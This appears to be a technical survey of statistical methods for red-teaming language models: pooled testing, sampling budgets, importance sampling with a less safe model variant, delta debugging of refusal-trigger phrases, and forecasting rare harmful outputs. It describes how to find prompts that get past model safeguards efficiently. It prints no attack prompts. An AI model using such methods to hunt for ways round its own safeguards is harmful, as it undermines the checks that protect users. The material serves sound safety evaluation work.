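Sampling each of the 10,000 prompts in the running example 299 times would take about 3 million queries, but small samples rule out very little. After five clean responses, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the prompt's failure rate p is below 45%.

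### What counts as a failing input

One option is to call a prompt failing if p is above a threshold such as 50%, which picks out prompts that fail routinely. Another is to call it failing if users should expect at least one failure within a given number of uses, which can make the threshold far lower. If people send a prompt a million times a day, a failure probability of one in a million produces one failure a day on average.

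*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a threshold for some forecasts and, for others, the chance of at least one failure when users send many different prompts once each. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 10,000 prompts that each have a 0.03% probability of failure, it is 95%. Group testing has little to offer in that case because there is no small set of failing inputs to find.

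The choice of definition can change the prevalence greatly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Pooling is promising at a prevalence of 1.6%, but at 74% it is worse than testing prompts one at a time.

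Counting a prompt as failing after one flag in 10,000 responses also makes the result very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would flag 63% of perfectly safe prompts at least once. The judge's rate must have been lower on Olmo's responses, since 82% of the requests drew no flag. If false flags were spread evenly, at most about one response in 50,000 was falsely flagged. The judge may have made more mistakes on the other models' responses.

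### What a pooled test is worth when failures are rare

Suppose a pool contains one prompt with p = 0.01, and that this prompt fails as often in company as it does alone. The pool then tests negative 99% of the time, even if the judge is perfect. For the tester, this is the same as the Z channel described earlier, in which tests miss failing prompts but never flag harmless ones. Its capacity is

log₂(1 + p(1 − p)^((1 − p)/p)) bits per test.

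For small p, the capacity is roughly 0.53p bits per test. At p = 0.01 that is about 0.0053 bits, so it takes about 188 tests to learn as much as one perfectly reliable test can provide.

A simple search comes close to this limit. Suppose a pool of 512 prompts has tested positive once, so it contains a prompt that can fail. Ordinary splitting no longer works, because a negative result on one half doesn't show that the failing prompt is in the other. But the tester can alternate between the two halves until one tests positive. This takes about 200 tests on average and gives one bit of information, or 0.005 bits per test. Nine such steps find the prompt in about 1,800 tests.

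Testing the 512 prompts one at a time, and repeating the list until one failed, would take about 51,000 queries. If the failing prompt always failed, pooling would take 9 tests and testing one at a time would take about 256. Pooling therefore reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 28 in both cases, but both methods need roughly 200 times as many tests when the prompt fails only some of the time. Identifying all ten failing prompts in the running example would take at least about 20,900 pooled tests under the Z-channel model, compared with 112 if they always failed.

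The dilution model is more realistic when a pool contains several such prompts, because each one gets its own chance to fail. Aldridge and colleagues report that the number of tests for this model is of order k log n / p², where n is the number of prompts and k is the number that can fail. Reducing p from 10% to 1% multiplies this figure by 100, but multiplies the minimum number of tests for the Z channel by only about ten.

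The two results scale differently because they are different kinds of bound. The Z-channel capacity limits what any method can achieve, whereas the dilution result says how many tests are enough, up to an unspecified constant. The dilution result comes from *Boolean Compressed Sensing and Noisy Group Testing* (Atia and Saligrama, 2009) and applies to random pools whose size doesn't depend on p. It must be too pessimistic in at least some cases, because if only one prompt on the list can fail, the two models are identical and the number of tests grows as 1/p.

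Arpino, Grometto and Bandeira (2021), in *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime*, showed more generally that with larger pools the number of tests grows as 1/p rather than 1/p². Their pools contain an average of 0.69/p failing items, which keeps about half the pools positive. They proved that no way of interpreting the results from such pools can improve on 1/p growth as p approaches zero. At p = 0.01, however, each pool would need about 69 failing prompts. The running example has only ten, so even a pool of the entire list would test positive less than 10% of the time.

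False flags are a bigger obstacle. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of pools, the half with the failing prompt tests positive 1.99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The first positive therefore points to the wrong half a third of the time, and a nine-step search will almost certainly end at the wrong prompt. A person could prevent this by checking every positive, or about 27 outputs per search. Without such checks, pooling can find rare failures only if the judge's false-positive rate is well below p.

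### Failures that five responses miss

Evaluations often sample only a few responses per prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* measures the failures this misses, using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Two small models answered each prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. A hidden failure is a prompt that passed all five times in the first run but failed at least once in the second.

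| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of responses that failed, first run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of responses that failed, second run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, first run | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, second run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Hidden failures | 790 | 214 |

Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but missed at least half of the prompts that could fail. The overall rate is an average over 28,000 responses, so it is precise even if each prompt contributes only a few, but a particular prompt is identified only if at least one of its own responses fails.

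The researchers then asked whether a tester could guess where the hidden failures were. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of the prompts and the results of the first run, and used it to score only prompts it had not been trained on. Among the prompts with no failures so far, the 10% with the highest scores contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma. A random 10% of those prompts would contain about 10% of the hidden failures. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well as the classifier.

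For Qwen, sampling the top-ranked 10% of prompts 150 times each takes about 370 queries per hidden failure found, compared with about 940 for randomly chosen prompts. For Gemma, the figures are about 2,100 and 3,900. The ranking roughly halves the number of queries needed, but most hidden failures are outside the top 10%. Some apparent hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes. In a check of 200 responses, a human reviewer rejected 19% of the failures the judge had flagged, and one false flag in 150 responses is enough for a prompt to be counted as a hidden failure.

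### Forecasting the worst prompts from a small sample

A developer may care more about the prompts that users will send than about the much smaller number already tested. Jones and colleagues use the highest failure probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest among many future prompts.

Their method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. The theory suggests that, in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds p is roughly a straight-line function of −ln(−ln p). The researchers fit this line to the ten highest failure probabilities in the sample and extend it.

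Suppose the top 1% of prompts have failure probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the minimum probability goes from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. That gives a failure probability of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

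The main test covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-fitting method.

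In most of these experiments, "failure" meant producing one particular harmful text, because researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed text without sampling. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they estimated p by checking at least 100 sampled responses per prompt for key terms. The average error there was only a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts can also help divide a red-teaming budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could generate prompts with a cheap model or with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Using the forecasts, the tester would choose the better option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% by always choosing the option that was usually better. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

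All of this assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the sample. An attacker who learns from each refusal will break that assumption. Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but they tested those forecasts on a random split of 25 rewordings of each request. Most of the "unseen" prompts therefore closely resembled ones already measured.

### Estimating a rare failure without waiting for it

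Importance sampling measures a small p by drawing responses from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues use a modified, less safe version of the target model. For each response x, they calculate its probability under both models and estimate p as the average of

h(x) × (probability of x under the target model) / (probability of x under the modified model),

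where h(x) is 1 if the judge considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one response in 10,000 from the target model is harmful and one in ten from the modified model is, and that every harmful response is 1,000 times more likely under the modified model. Of 500 samples from the modified model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, and is typically off by about 13%. If the 500 samples came from the target model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

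Real responses don't all have the same ratio, so the estimates are noisier than this. If the modified model rarely produces some kinds of harmful response, a small sample may miss them and make the estimate of p too low. Even so, in tests on the same 313 requests and five models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction was largest for the rarest failures.

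The researchers left out requests that produced no failures in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so this comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack, and the judge's errors affect its results.

These estimates take less computation, which let Angell and colleagues check how much wording matters. Ordinary rewordings often changed a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Trying new wordings may therefore be much more productive for a tester than repeating the original.

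### More prompts, or more samples of each?

Suppose a tester has 3,000 queries for the running example and wants to find as many of the ten failing prompts as possible. The table shows how many the tester finds on average, assuming that the judge is always right and that all ten prompts have the same failure probability.

| How the tester spends 3,000 queries | p = 100% | p = 50% | p = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
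| 3,000 prompts, once each | 3 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| 600 prompts, 5 times each | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.029 |
| 100 prompts, 30 times each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.026 |
| 10 prompts, 300 times each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Trying a new prompt is always better here than repeating an old one, because each clean response makes it a little less likely that the old prompt can fail at all. When p is 1%, a clean response is such weak evidence that moderate repetition is only slightly worse.

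The AIRBench results show the same pattern. Qwen failed 7.5% of the time when given a randomly chosen prompt once, so trying new prompts would find a failing one about every 13 queries. Finding each hidden failure took about 370 queries, even with the ranking. But new prompts mostly reveal the failures that happen often, so a tester who wants the rare ones has to repeat prompts.

Repeating also makes sense when new prompts take a lot of work to produce. If writing and checking a prompt takes as much effort as ten queries, the most efficient way to find prompts that fail 1% of the time is to try each about 41 times. For the same total effort, this finds about seven times as many of them as trying each once. For prompts that fail half the time, three tries are best. Angell and colleagues make a similar point about automated attacks that search at length for each new prompt but then sample only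 one response.

If the judge raises false alarms, the tester must also decide which flagged prompts to recheck. Statisticians have studied this as a coin problem. A bag contains mostly "light" coins and a few "heavy" ones that land heads more often, and the player tries to find a heavy coin in as few flips as possible. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012) gives an optimal strategy for players who know how rare the heavy coins are and how often each kind lands heads. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (2016) explains why the problem is hard without that knowledge: heavy coins may be difficult to find because they are very rare or because they behave almost like light ones, and a red team usually doesn't know which applies.

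A prompt that fails rarely can take far more queries to identify than one that fails often. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 can fail and the judge independently flags 1% of harmless responses. If a suspect prompt fails half the time, it takes about seven responses on average to become 99% sure that it is a failing input. If it fails 1% of the time, it takes about 3,000. In that case, a reliable human reviewer who read the flagged responses could confirm the failure after about 100 queries on average, and would also read about one false flag.

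## Can one query test many inputs at once?

A tester can put 32 prompts into one request, or 32 answers in front of one judge, but unlike a test on mixed blood, this may not show whether at least one of them fails, because language models sometimes answer a question differently when another question shares the request. Pooling also reduces the number of tokens much less than the number of tests. In the running example, Dorfman's method takes 94% fewer tests than checking prompts one at a time but only 57% fewer tokens, because a model still has to read every prompt.

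A pool could take four forms:

| What the tester pools | What one test covers | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | One request to the target model with several candidate prompts in it | A prompt may fail alone but pass in company, or the reverse |
| Outputs | One judge call on several answers that the target model gave separately | The judge may overlook a violation among many harmless answers, or raise a false alarm |
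| Internal features | One pass through a classifier that merges several inputs | Merging may hide the failing input |
| Parts of one prompt | One request with some parts of a known failing prompt removed | The remaining parts may fail for a different reason |

### Several prompts in one request

Group testing assumes that a prompt behaves the same in a pool as it does alone. A language model writes its answers in order, so its answer to the seventh prompt can depend on every prompt in the request and on the six answers it has already written.

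The best results for this kind of batching come from Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*. They tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on questions from 13 benchmarks, asked either one at a time or in batches of 5, 10 or 15 from the same benchmark. The models averaged 710 reasoning tokens per question in batches of 15, down from 2,950 for single questions. The paper calls this a 4.5-fold reduction, although its averages give about 4.2. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

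Part of the gain came from avoiding a failure that occurred on single questions, where the models sometimes kept reconsidering a correct answer until they ran out of tokens and were marked wrong. DeepSeek-R1's score on the SciTab benchmark rose from 71% to 97%, which accounts for more than a third of that model's average gain. Scores on some tasks fell in small batches. On one information-extraction task, o1's score dropped from 31.8% to 25.2% in batches of five, then recovered to 33.9% in batches of 15.

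These results are more encouraging for people who want correct answers from fewer queries than for a red team. Srivastava and colleagues found that models picked up patterns from earlier questions and used them on later ones, which is interference even though it helped. A red team wants to know what the target model does when a user sends a prompt by itself, so a batch that makes the model behave better could hide real failures.

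Prompts can also combine to produce a result that none of them would produce alone. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They extracted the phrases that triggered refusals and wrote new harmless prompts around them. One trigger phrase was often too weak to cause a refusal reliably, so they put two related phrases in each prompt. If the effects of prompts in a pool add up in the same way, the pool could test positive even though the tester would find no failures when retesting each prompt alone.

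A red team could measure these effects before relying on pools. It could take a prompt that always fails alone, mix it with 31 harmless ones and see whether the pool tests positive. If 50 such pools, each with a different failing prompt, all tested positive, the team could be 95% confident that pools miss fewer than about 6% of failures like these. Testing pools of only harmless prompts would show the false-alarm rate.

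### Several outputs in one judge call

Pooling outputs is safer because the target model still answers each prompt separately, and the tester combines the answers only when sending them to the judge. This can reduce judge calls, but the tester still sends 10,000 queries to the target model.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, and compared using a separate call for each criterion with using one call for the whole list. They treated the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict.

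Judging the whole list at once reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. Repeatability, measured by running the same prompt five times, also fell in seven of eight. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, became more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

This experiment had a judge check one answer against several criteria in a single call, whereas a pooled test would have it check several answers to different prompts. The pooled test could be easier because each answer is separate, or harder because there is more to read. If the smaller judge's bias towards "yes" carried over, asking "does this break the rule?" would produce more false alarms, while asking "is this acceptable?" would produce more misses.

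In November 2026, Delaunay measured interference more directly in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* Most of the models tested were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For each of 900 inputs, Delaunay asked a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false question, first in separate requests and then together in one request. The table shows how often the answer changed.

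| Model | Multiple choice | True or false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laya-421M | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| d1-3B | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Tev1-4B | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Nimble-9B | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| Clef-27B | 0.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Gemma4-8B, a general-purpose model | 1.8% | 36.2% |

Identical requests gave identical answers, so these changes were not random. Some may have corrected wrong answers. But a pooled verdict is hard to interpret if one answer in seven depends on what else is in the request.

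The lowest rates also need careful interpretation. Laya's answers barely changed because the software running it processed the two questions separately. Tev1-0.8B had changed many of its true-or-false answers under an earlier version of the same software, so a tester would need to repeat the check after every software update.

Delaunay then replaced one of the two questions with an irrelevant one, "Is the text written in English?". Across the six models in this control, at most 1.8% of answers changed. Nimble-9B's rate on the multiple-choice question fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on the 450 inputs in this part of the study. The interference therefore came from combining related questions, not from the length of the request.

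This suggests that a red team should pool unrelated outputs where it can, though this may be difficult because red-team prompts often test the same rule. Changing the order doesn't reliably help. Clef-Flash-9B changed far fewer true-or-false answers when that question came first, while Nimble-9B changed more.

### How false alarms add up

A larger batch of harmless outputs is more likely to test positive, even if the judge treats each output exactly as it would alone. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and these errors are independent, a batch of m harmless outputs tests positive with probability 1 − 0.99^m.

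| Outputs in a clean batch | Chance of a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 32 | 27% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 512 | 99.4% |

In the running example, Dorfman's method takes about 630 tests when every verdict is right. With a 1% false-positive rate per output, about 83 of the 303 clean pools would also test positive, and checking their members would bring the total to about 3,300. Smaller pools would need fewer tests, about 2,050 on average with ten outputs in each. The false positives increase the number of tests about as much as a rise in prevalence from 0.1% to 1.1% would.

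False alarms are a bigger problem for halving. When 99.4% of clean pools of 512 test positive, a positive result gives the tester almost no information. To keep the false-alarm rate for those pools at 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only one harmless output in 10,000.

Real errors may cluster, for instance on harmless answers about one sensitive subject. The tester could then pool similar outputs together, so that false alarms would spoil fewer pools. But Delaunay's results suggest that related items are the most likely to interfere with each other.

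Pooling also gives the judge an extra chance to miss a failure. Dorfman's method finds a failing prompt only if the judge flags both the pool and the individual output. If the judge catches 90% of failures each time, independently, the tester finds about eight of the ten failing prompts, instead of the nine found by judging every output individually.

### Mixing images inside a neural network

The closest equivalent to pooling blood samples comes from image moderation. Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, searched 48,800 images for the 0.1% that showed firearms. They modified an image classifier to check up to 16 images in one pass.

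They first tried averaging the images pixel by pixel, like a multiple exposure. This caused severe dilution. The system found 92% of the firearms when it averaged two images at a time, but only 64% when it averaged four.

Merging the images later worked much better. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the early layers pick out features such as edges and textures. Liang and Zou ran the first fifth of the layers on each image separately, then kept the strongest signal for each feature across the group and ran the remaining layers once. With this design, a harmless image can't cancel out a strong signal from a firearm, which is probably why the method still found every firearm in groups of 16.

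The best version merged images in stages and split positive groups into smaller ones. This cut the number of passes about sevenfold, from 48,800 to 6,726. Computation fell only about fourfold, to 26.43% of the original, because the early layers still had to process every image separately.

False alarms also rose quickly with group size. In a simpler version that tested each image in a positive group individually, groups of 16 required 3,050 passes in the first round and 15,626 in total. The difference implies that 786 groups tested positive, but there were only about 49 firearms, so about a quarter of the clean groups must have been false alarms. The original classifier wrongly flagged just 0.18% of individual images, so independent errors would have produced false alarms in less than 3% of clean groups.

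Most of these false alarms disappeared in later rounds. Every version had a lower final false-positive rate than individual testing, because the system reported an image only after it had tested positive at least twice. The best version's rate was 0.02%.

Each extra pool adds computation in Liang and Zou's system, so placing an image in many overlapping pools is impractical. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* addresses this by computing each image's early features once and reusing them in every pool that contains the image. Because the pools overlap, this method can correct some wrong pool results, including false negatives.

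A red team could try the same approach with a classifier that judges text, an extension Liang and Zou left for future work. The team would need access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples for retraining it. The method doesn't suit the target model itself, because merging prompts inside that model would change how it works, and the test would no longer show how the original model behaves.

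### Taking one failing prompt apart

Once a tester has found a failing prompt, they may want to know which part of it causes the failure. Software engineers have a standard method for this called delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, set out for inputs that crash a program. It works as follows:

1. Split the failing input into two pieces and test each alone. If one still causes the failure, keep it and start again.
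2. If neither does, split the input into twice as many pieces. Test each piece alone, then test the input with each piece removed.
3. Whenever a smaller input still fails, continue with that one.
4. Stop when the pieces are as small as possible and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

*Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier version of Zeller's work, describes a case in which the Mozilla web browser crashed while printing a page after 95 user actions. Delta debugging showed that three of those actions were enough to cause the crash, and reduced the page from 896 lines of code to one. The two searches took 139 tests in total.

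For an input with n parts, the method needs at most 2 log₂ n tests if a single part causes the failure and every piece containing that part fails. In the worst case, it needs n² + 3n tests. For a prompt with 64 phrases, these limits are 12 and 4,288 tests.

Binary splitting can be used to find the phrases a prompt needs in order to fail if the tester removes a set of phrases and checks whether the failure disappears. It disappears if the set contains at least one necessary phrase, just as a pool tests positive if it contains at least one failing input. Testing whether the remaining phrases still cause the failure doesn't fit this pattern, because the prompt may fail only if all the necessary phrases are still there.

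If three of the 64 phrases are necessary, the counting bound gives a minimum of 16 tests. Hwang's method needs at most 18, compared with 64 for removing the phrases one at a time. It requires the failure to have a single cause, made up of those three phrases. The test must also be monotone, meaning that if some phrases are enough to cause the failure, adding others never prevents it. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten the instructions given to AI agents, includes this condition in its description of delta debugging.

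Language can easily break the condition, because an extra sentence of context may change how a model responds to a request. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their work on wrongful refusals. They used delta debugging to find the phrases responsible, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process, and had to adapt the method in three ways:

- **Keeping the text readable.** Deleting random words often produces nonsense, so they removed whole sentences first and individual words only once a single sentence was left.
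- **Deciding what counts as a failure.** A program either crashes or doesn't, but a refusal can be partial, so they used a small safety model as the judge.
- **Limiting the number of queries.** Trying every combination of words would take far too many, so they removed large blocks first and smaller ones later.

They also made the target model always choose its most likely token, to reduce random variation. Rewording only the phrases they found reduced wrongful refusals by an average of 69% on two benchmarks.

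A phrase found this way may not be the only cause. The Mozilla page contained several copies of the code that caused the crash, and delta debugging returned just one. If a prompt has two phrases that can each cause the failure alone, a tester who removes one phrase at a time would still see the failure and wrongly conclude that neither phrase matters. Delta debugging avoids that mistake by keeping one of them, but the tester has to run it again on the rest of the prompt to find the other.

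### Judges that name or count the failures

A judge who has read 32 answers and found a violation can usually say which answer contains it, so reporting only that at least one answer breaks the rule would discard information.

The minimum of 112 tests for the running example assumes that each test has two possible results. If a judge instead names the first failing output in a pool of m, or reports that there are none, each test has m + 1 possible results. T tests can then produce up to (m + 1)^T sequences of results instead of 2^T, so the yes-or-no counting bound no longer applies.

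Researchers call this cascaded group testing. In the adaptive version, with perfect verdicts and no limit on pool size, the tester asks for the first failure in the whole list, removes it and asks again. This finds all ten failing prompts in ten tests, plus one to confirm that none remain. Finding all ten can't take fewer than ten tests, because each test identifies at most one failure.

McMorrow, Karamchandani and Jaggi (2026), in *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing*, showed how to do this without waiting for results. Every test covers the whole list in a new random order. Each of the k failing items has a 1/k chance of coming first, so the tester gradually collects them all, like someone collecting a set of random picture cards. To keep the chance of missing any below δ, the tester needs at most about

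k ln(k/δ) tests.

For ten failing prompts and a 5% risk, this is 53, whether the list contains 10,000 prompts or 10 million.

The advantage shrinks if the judge can read only a limited number of outputs at once. For pools of at most G items, McMorrow and colleagues multiply the number of tests by

1 / (1 − e^(−kG/n)).

With G = 512, this raises the number of tests from 53 to about 132. With G = 32, it raises the number to about 1,680, because most pools contain no failing prompts. They also proved that any fixed design with pools of 32 needs at least about 281 tests at this error rate. The main limit at this pool size is coverage, since 281 pools of 32 are barely enough to include most of the list once.

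An adaptive tester with the same judge needs far fewer than 1,680 tests. It can divide the list into 313 pools of 32 and retest the rest of a pool whenever the judge identifies a failing input. This takes at most 323 tests, about half as many as Dorfman's method.

A judge could instead count the failures in each pool, which researchers call quantitative group testing. If ten prompts fail, a count has at most 11 possible values, so identifying them takes at least 33 tests by the same argument as before. Li, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem*, report that on long lists the number of tests needed is of order

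k log(n/k) / log k.

Each of their pools contains a random half of the list, or about 5,000 prompts in the running example. Interpreting the counts is also difficult. The simplest method scores each item by adding up the counts of the pools that contain it, then picks the k items with the highest scores. Li and colleagues prove that this works with about 1,700 tests in the running example, though it may need fewer in practice. Methods that come closer to the minimum number of tests can take far too long to compute.

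Inaccurate counts reduce the benefit. If each count has a random error with standard deviation σ, the log k in the formula becomes log(1 + k/σ²). When σ is about √k, or three failures in the running example, the formula gives k log₂(n/k), the same order as for yes-or-no tests. If a judge can detect whether a pool contains any failures but can't estimate how many, it may as well give a yes-or-no verdict.

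An output's position could also affect these richer verdicts, as it did for the smaller judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Shuffling the outputs before each test would make the judge less likely to miss the same one every time.

The most informative judge would give a separate verdict on every output in the pool. The tester would then not need group testing, since one query would identify all the failures. Batching would still avoid repeating the judge's instructions for each output, provided that the verdicts were as accurate as those from judging each output alone.

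### What pooling saves in tokens

Suppose each call includes 500 shared tokens, such as the judge's instructions and the rule under test, and 300 more for each prompt and the answer to it. The total is then

500 × (number of calls) + 300 × (number of prompts read, counting repeats).

The next table applies this to yes-or-no tests in the running example. It assumes that input and output tokens cost the same, every verdict is correct, items don't interfere with each other, and one call can hold a whole pool. For Dorfman's method and halving, it also assumes the worst arrangement of the ten failing prompts.

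| Method | Calls | Prompts read, counting repeats | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.0 million |
| Dorfman, pools of 32 | About 630 | 10,320 | 3.4 million |
| Halving, pools of 512 | 120 | 20,220 | 6.1 million |
| Nine shuffles, pools of about 667 | 164 | About 90,000 | 27.1 million |

Halving takes a fifth as many calls as Dorfman's method but nearly twice as many tokens. Each time a pool of 512 tests positive, the search must process another 511 prompts to find the failing one, and most of the pool may then return to the list. The average total for halving is somewhat lower, at about 5.4 million tokens.

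The two-round scheme with nine shuffles uses more than three times as many tokens here as testing prompts one at a time, because its first round includes every prompt nine times. It looked attractive when every test counted equally, but designs that put each item into many overlapping pools are a poor choice when larger pools take more resources to test.

Any method that checks every prompt must read each one at least once, which takes at least 3.0 million tokens. Pooling can reduce the total by at most a factor of 2.7, and Dorfman's method already achieves 2.3. A judge that identifies the first failure in each pool would reduce the total only slightly more, to about 3.3 million. In general, with s shared tokens per call and c tokens per prompt, pooling can reduce the total by at most a factor of (s + c)/c.

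Pooling is therefore most useful when the shared instructions are long. If they took 5,000 tokens instead of 500, testing prompts one at a time would use 53 million tokens, compared with 6.3 million for Dorfman's method and 6.7 million for halving. But if the provider charged a tenth of the usual price for repeating the same 500 tokens, Dorfman's method would cost 11% less than testing individually.

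False alarms reduce the savings further. With a 1% false-positive rate per output, Dorfman's method with pools of 32 uses about 5.5 million tokens. Pools of ten bring this down to 4.3 million.

Reasoning models could make pooling more efficient, because they may use fewer reasoning tokens per item in a batch. Suppose a judge used 2,950 reasoning tokens on a single output and 710 on each output in a batch of 15, as in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments. Batching would then reduce the total from 37.5 million tokens to 10.4 million, with a separate verdict on every output. That study didn't test judging, so a red team would first need to check that the shorter reasoning didn't lead to more mistakes.

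### When calls or human decisions are scarce

Sometimes the main constraint is the number of calls rather than tokens. If a provider allows only 1,000 calls a day, testing 10,000 prompts individually takes ten days, while Dorfman's method takes one day. Halving takes 120 calls, but many of them have to wait for earlier results. When calls are limited like this, paying for more tokens to save calls may be worthwhile.

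Testing answers in groups doesn't save work when a person judges them, because the person has to read every answer in a group before deciding. Checking 10,000 answers individually takes 10,000 readings, while Dorfman's method can take up to 10,320 and halving up to 20,220. The reader would also see which answer broke the rule, so reporting only a yes-or-no verdict for the group would create more work.

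Pooling saves human effort when one decision can cover many inputs without anyone reading each output. Suppose a red team is testing whether an AI agent ever changes a protected file. It could run the agent on 32 different prompts in a shared test environment, then check once whether the file had changed. This check would be a true pooled test and would take the same effort regardless of the number of prompts.

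The conditions from earlier sections would still apply. One run must not affect another, for example by leaving files that change what the next agent does, and a later run must not undo the damage. If the agent fails only some of the time, repeating half of the runs might not reproduce the failure. The tester could avoid that problem by saving a separate log of each run, but if software could search those logs for the change, it would find the failing prompt without repeating any runs.

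## What can be gained by choosing inputs one at a time?

A tester who sends one prompt per query can still learn about many prompts at once if similar prompts tend to fail together. In one experiment with equal budgets, using earlier results to choose the next prompt from a fixed list found 13 times as many failures as choosing at random. Most of the gain comes after the tester has found a few failures and can try prompts similar to them. A failing prompt that resembles no other is as hard to find this way as by random choice.

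### When some prompts are likelier to fail

The earlier theorems treat every set of ten prompts as equally likely to be the failing set, but testers often know more than that. Suppose exactly one of four prompts fails, and the tester puts the chances at 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/8 each for C and D. Testing A and B together, and then one prompt from whichever pair must contain the failure, always takes two tests. Testing A, then B, then C until the failure is identified takes one test half the time, two tests a quarter of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. With chances this uneven, no method does better on average than testing one prompt at a time, because 1.75 bits is also the entropy of the failing set, which is the sum of each possibility's probability times the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability.

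Kealy, Johnson and Piechocki (2014), in *The capacity of non-identical adaptive group testing*, studied longer lists in which each item i fails independently with its own probability pᵢ. The uncertainty is then

H = h(p₁) + h(p₂) + … + h(pₙ) bits,

where h is the entropy function from the earlier sections. T tests can identify the whole failing set with probability at most T/H.

In the running example, giving all 10,000 prompts the same 0.1% chance of failing makes H about 114 bits, slightly more than the earlier 111 because the number of failures is now uncertain too. Suppose instead that 500 prompts on a sensitive subject contain eight of the ten failures on average, and the other 9,500 contain two. H falls to about 86 bits, so knowing where most failures are likely to be removes only about a quarter of the uncertainty.

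The same hint is far more useful to someone testing prompts individually. Five hundred tests of prompts on the sensitive subject find eight failures on average, compared with half a failure for 500 tests of random prompts. Ideal pooled tests would still find failures faster, but their advantage shrinks from a factor of nearly 90 to about eight.

Kealy and colleagues' method for using such hints adapts Hwang's splitting:

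1. Discard the items that are almost certainly harmless.
2. Sort the rest into bins with similar probabilities, then divide each bin into pools expected to contain about half a failing item each. In the example, this means pools of about 32 prompts on the sensitive subject and 2,375 elsewhere.
3. Test each pool. If it is positive, search it with a tree that reaches the likelier items in fewer tests, remove the failing item and test the rest of the pool again.

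To keep the risk of error from discarding prompts to 2.5%, the tester may discard only those with less than a one-in-400,000 chance of failing, and a hunch that a prompt is harmless is rarely that reliable.

### When failures come in clusters

Correlation between prompts lowers the uncertainty further. In *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs*, Nikpey, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2025) list every possible failing set with its probability and update the list after each test. One of their examples has five items and only three possible failing sets. The table shows what happens if a tester tries prompt 4 and it passes.

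| Possible failing set | Chance at the start | Chance after prompt 4 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 1 and 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 and 5 | 50% | 0% |

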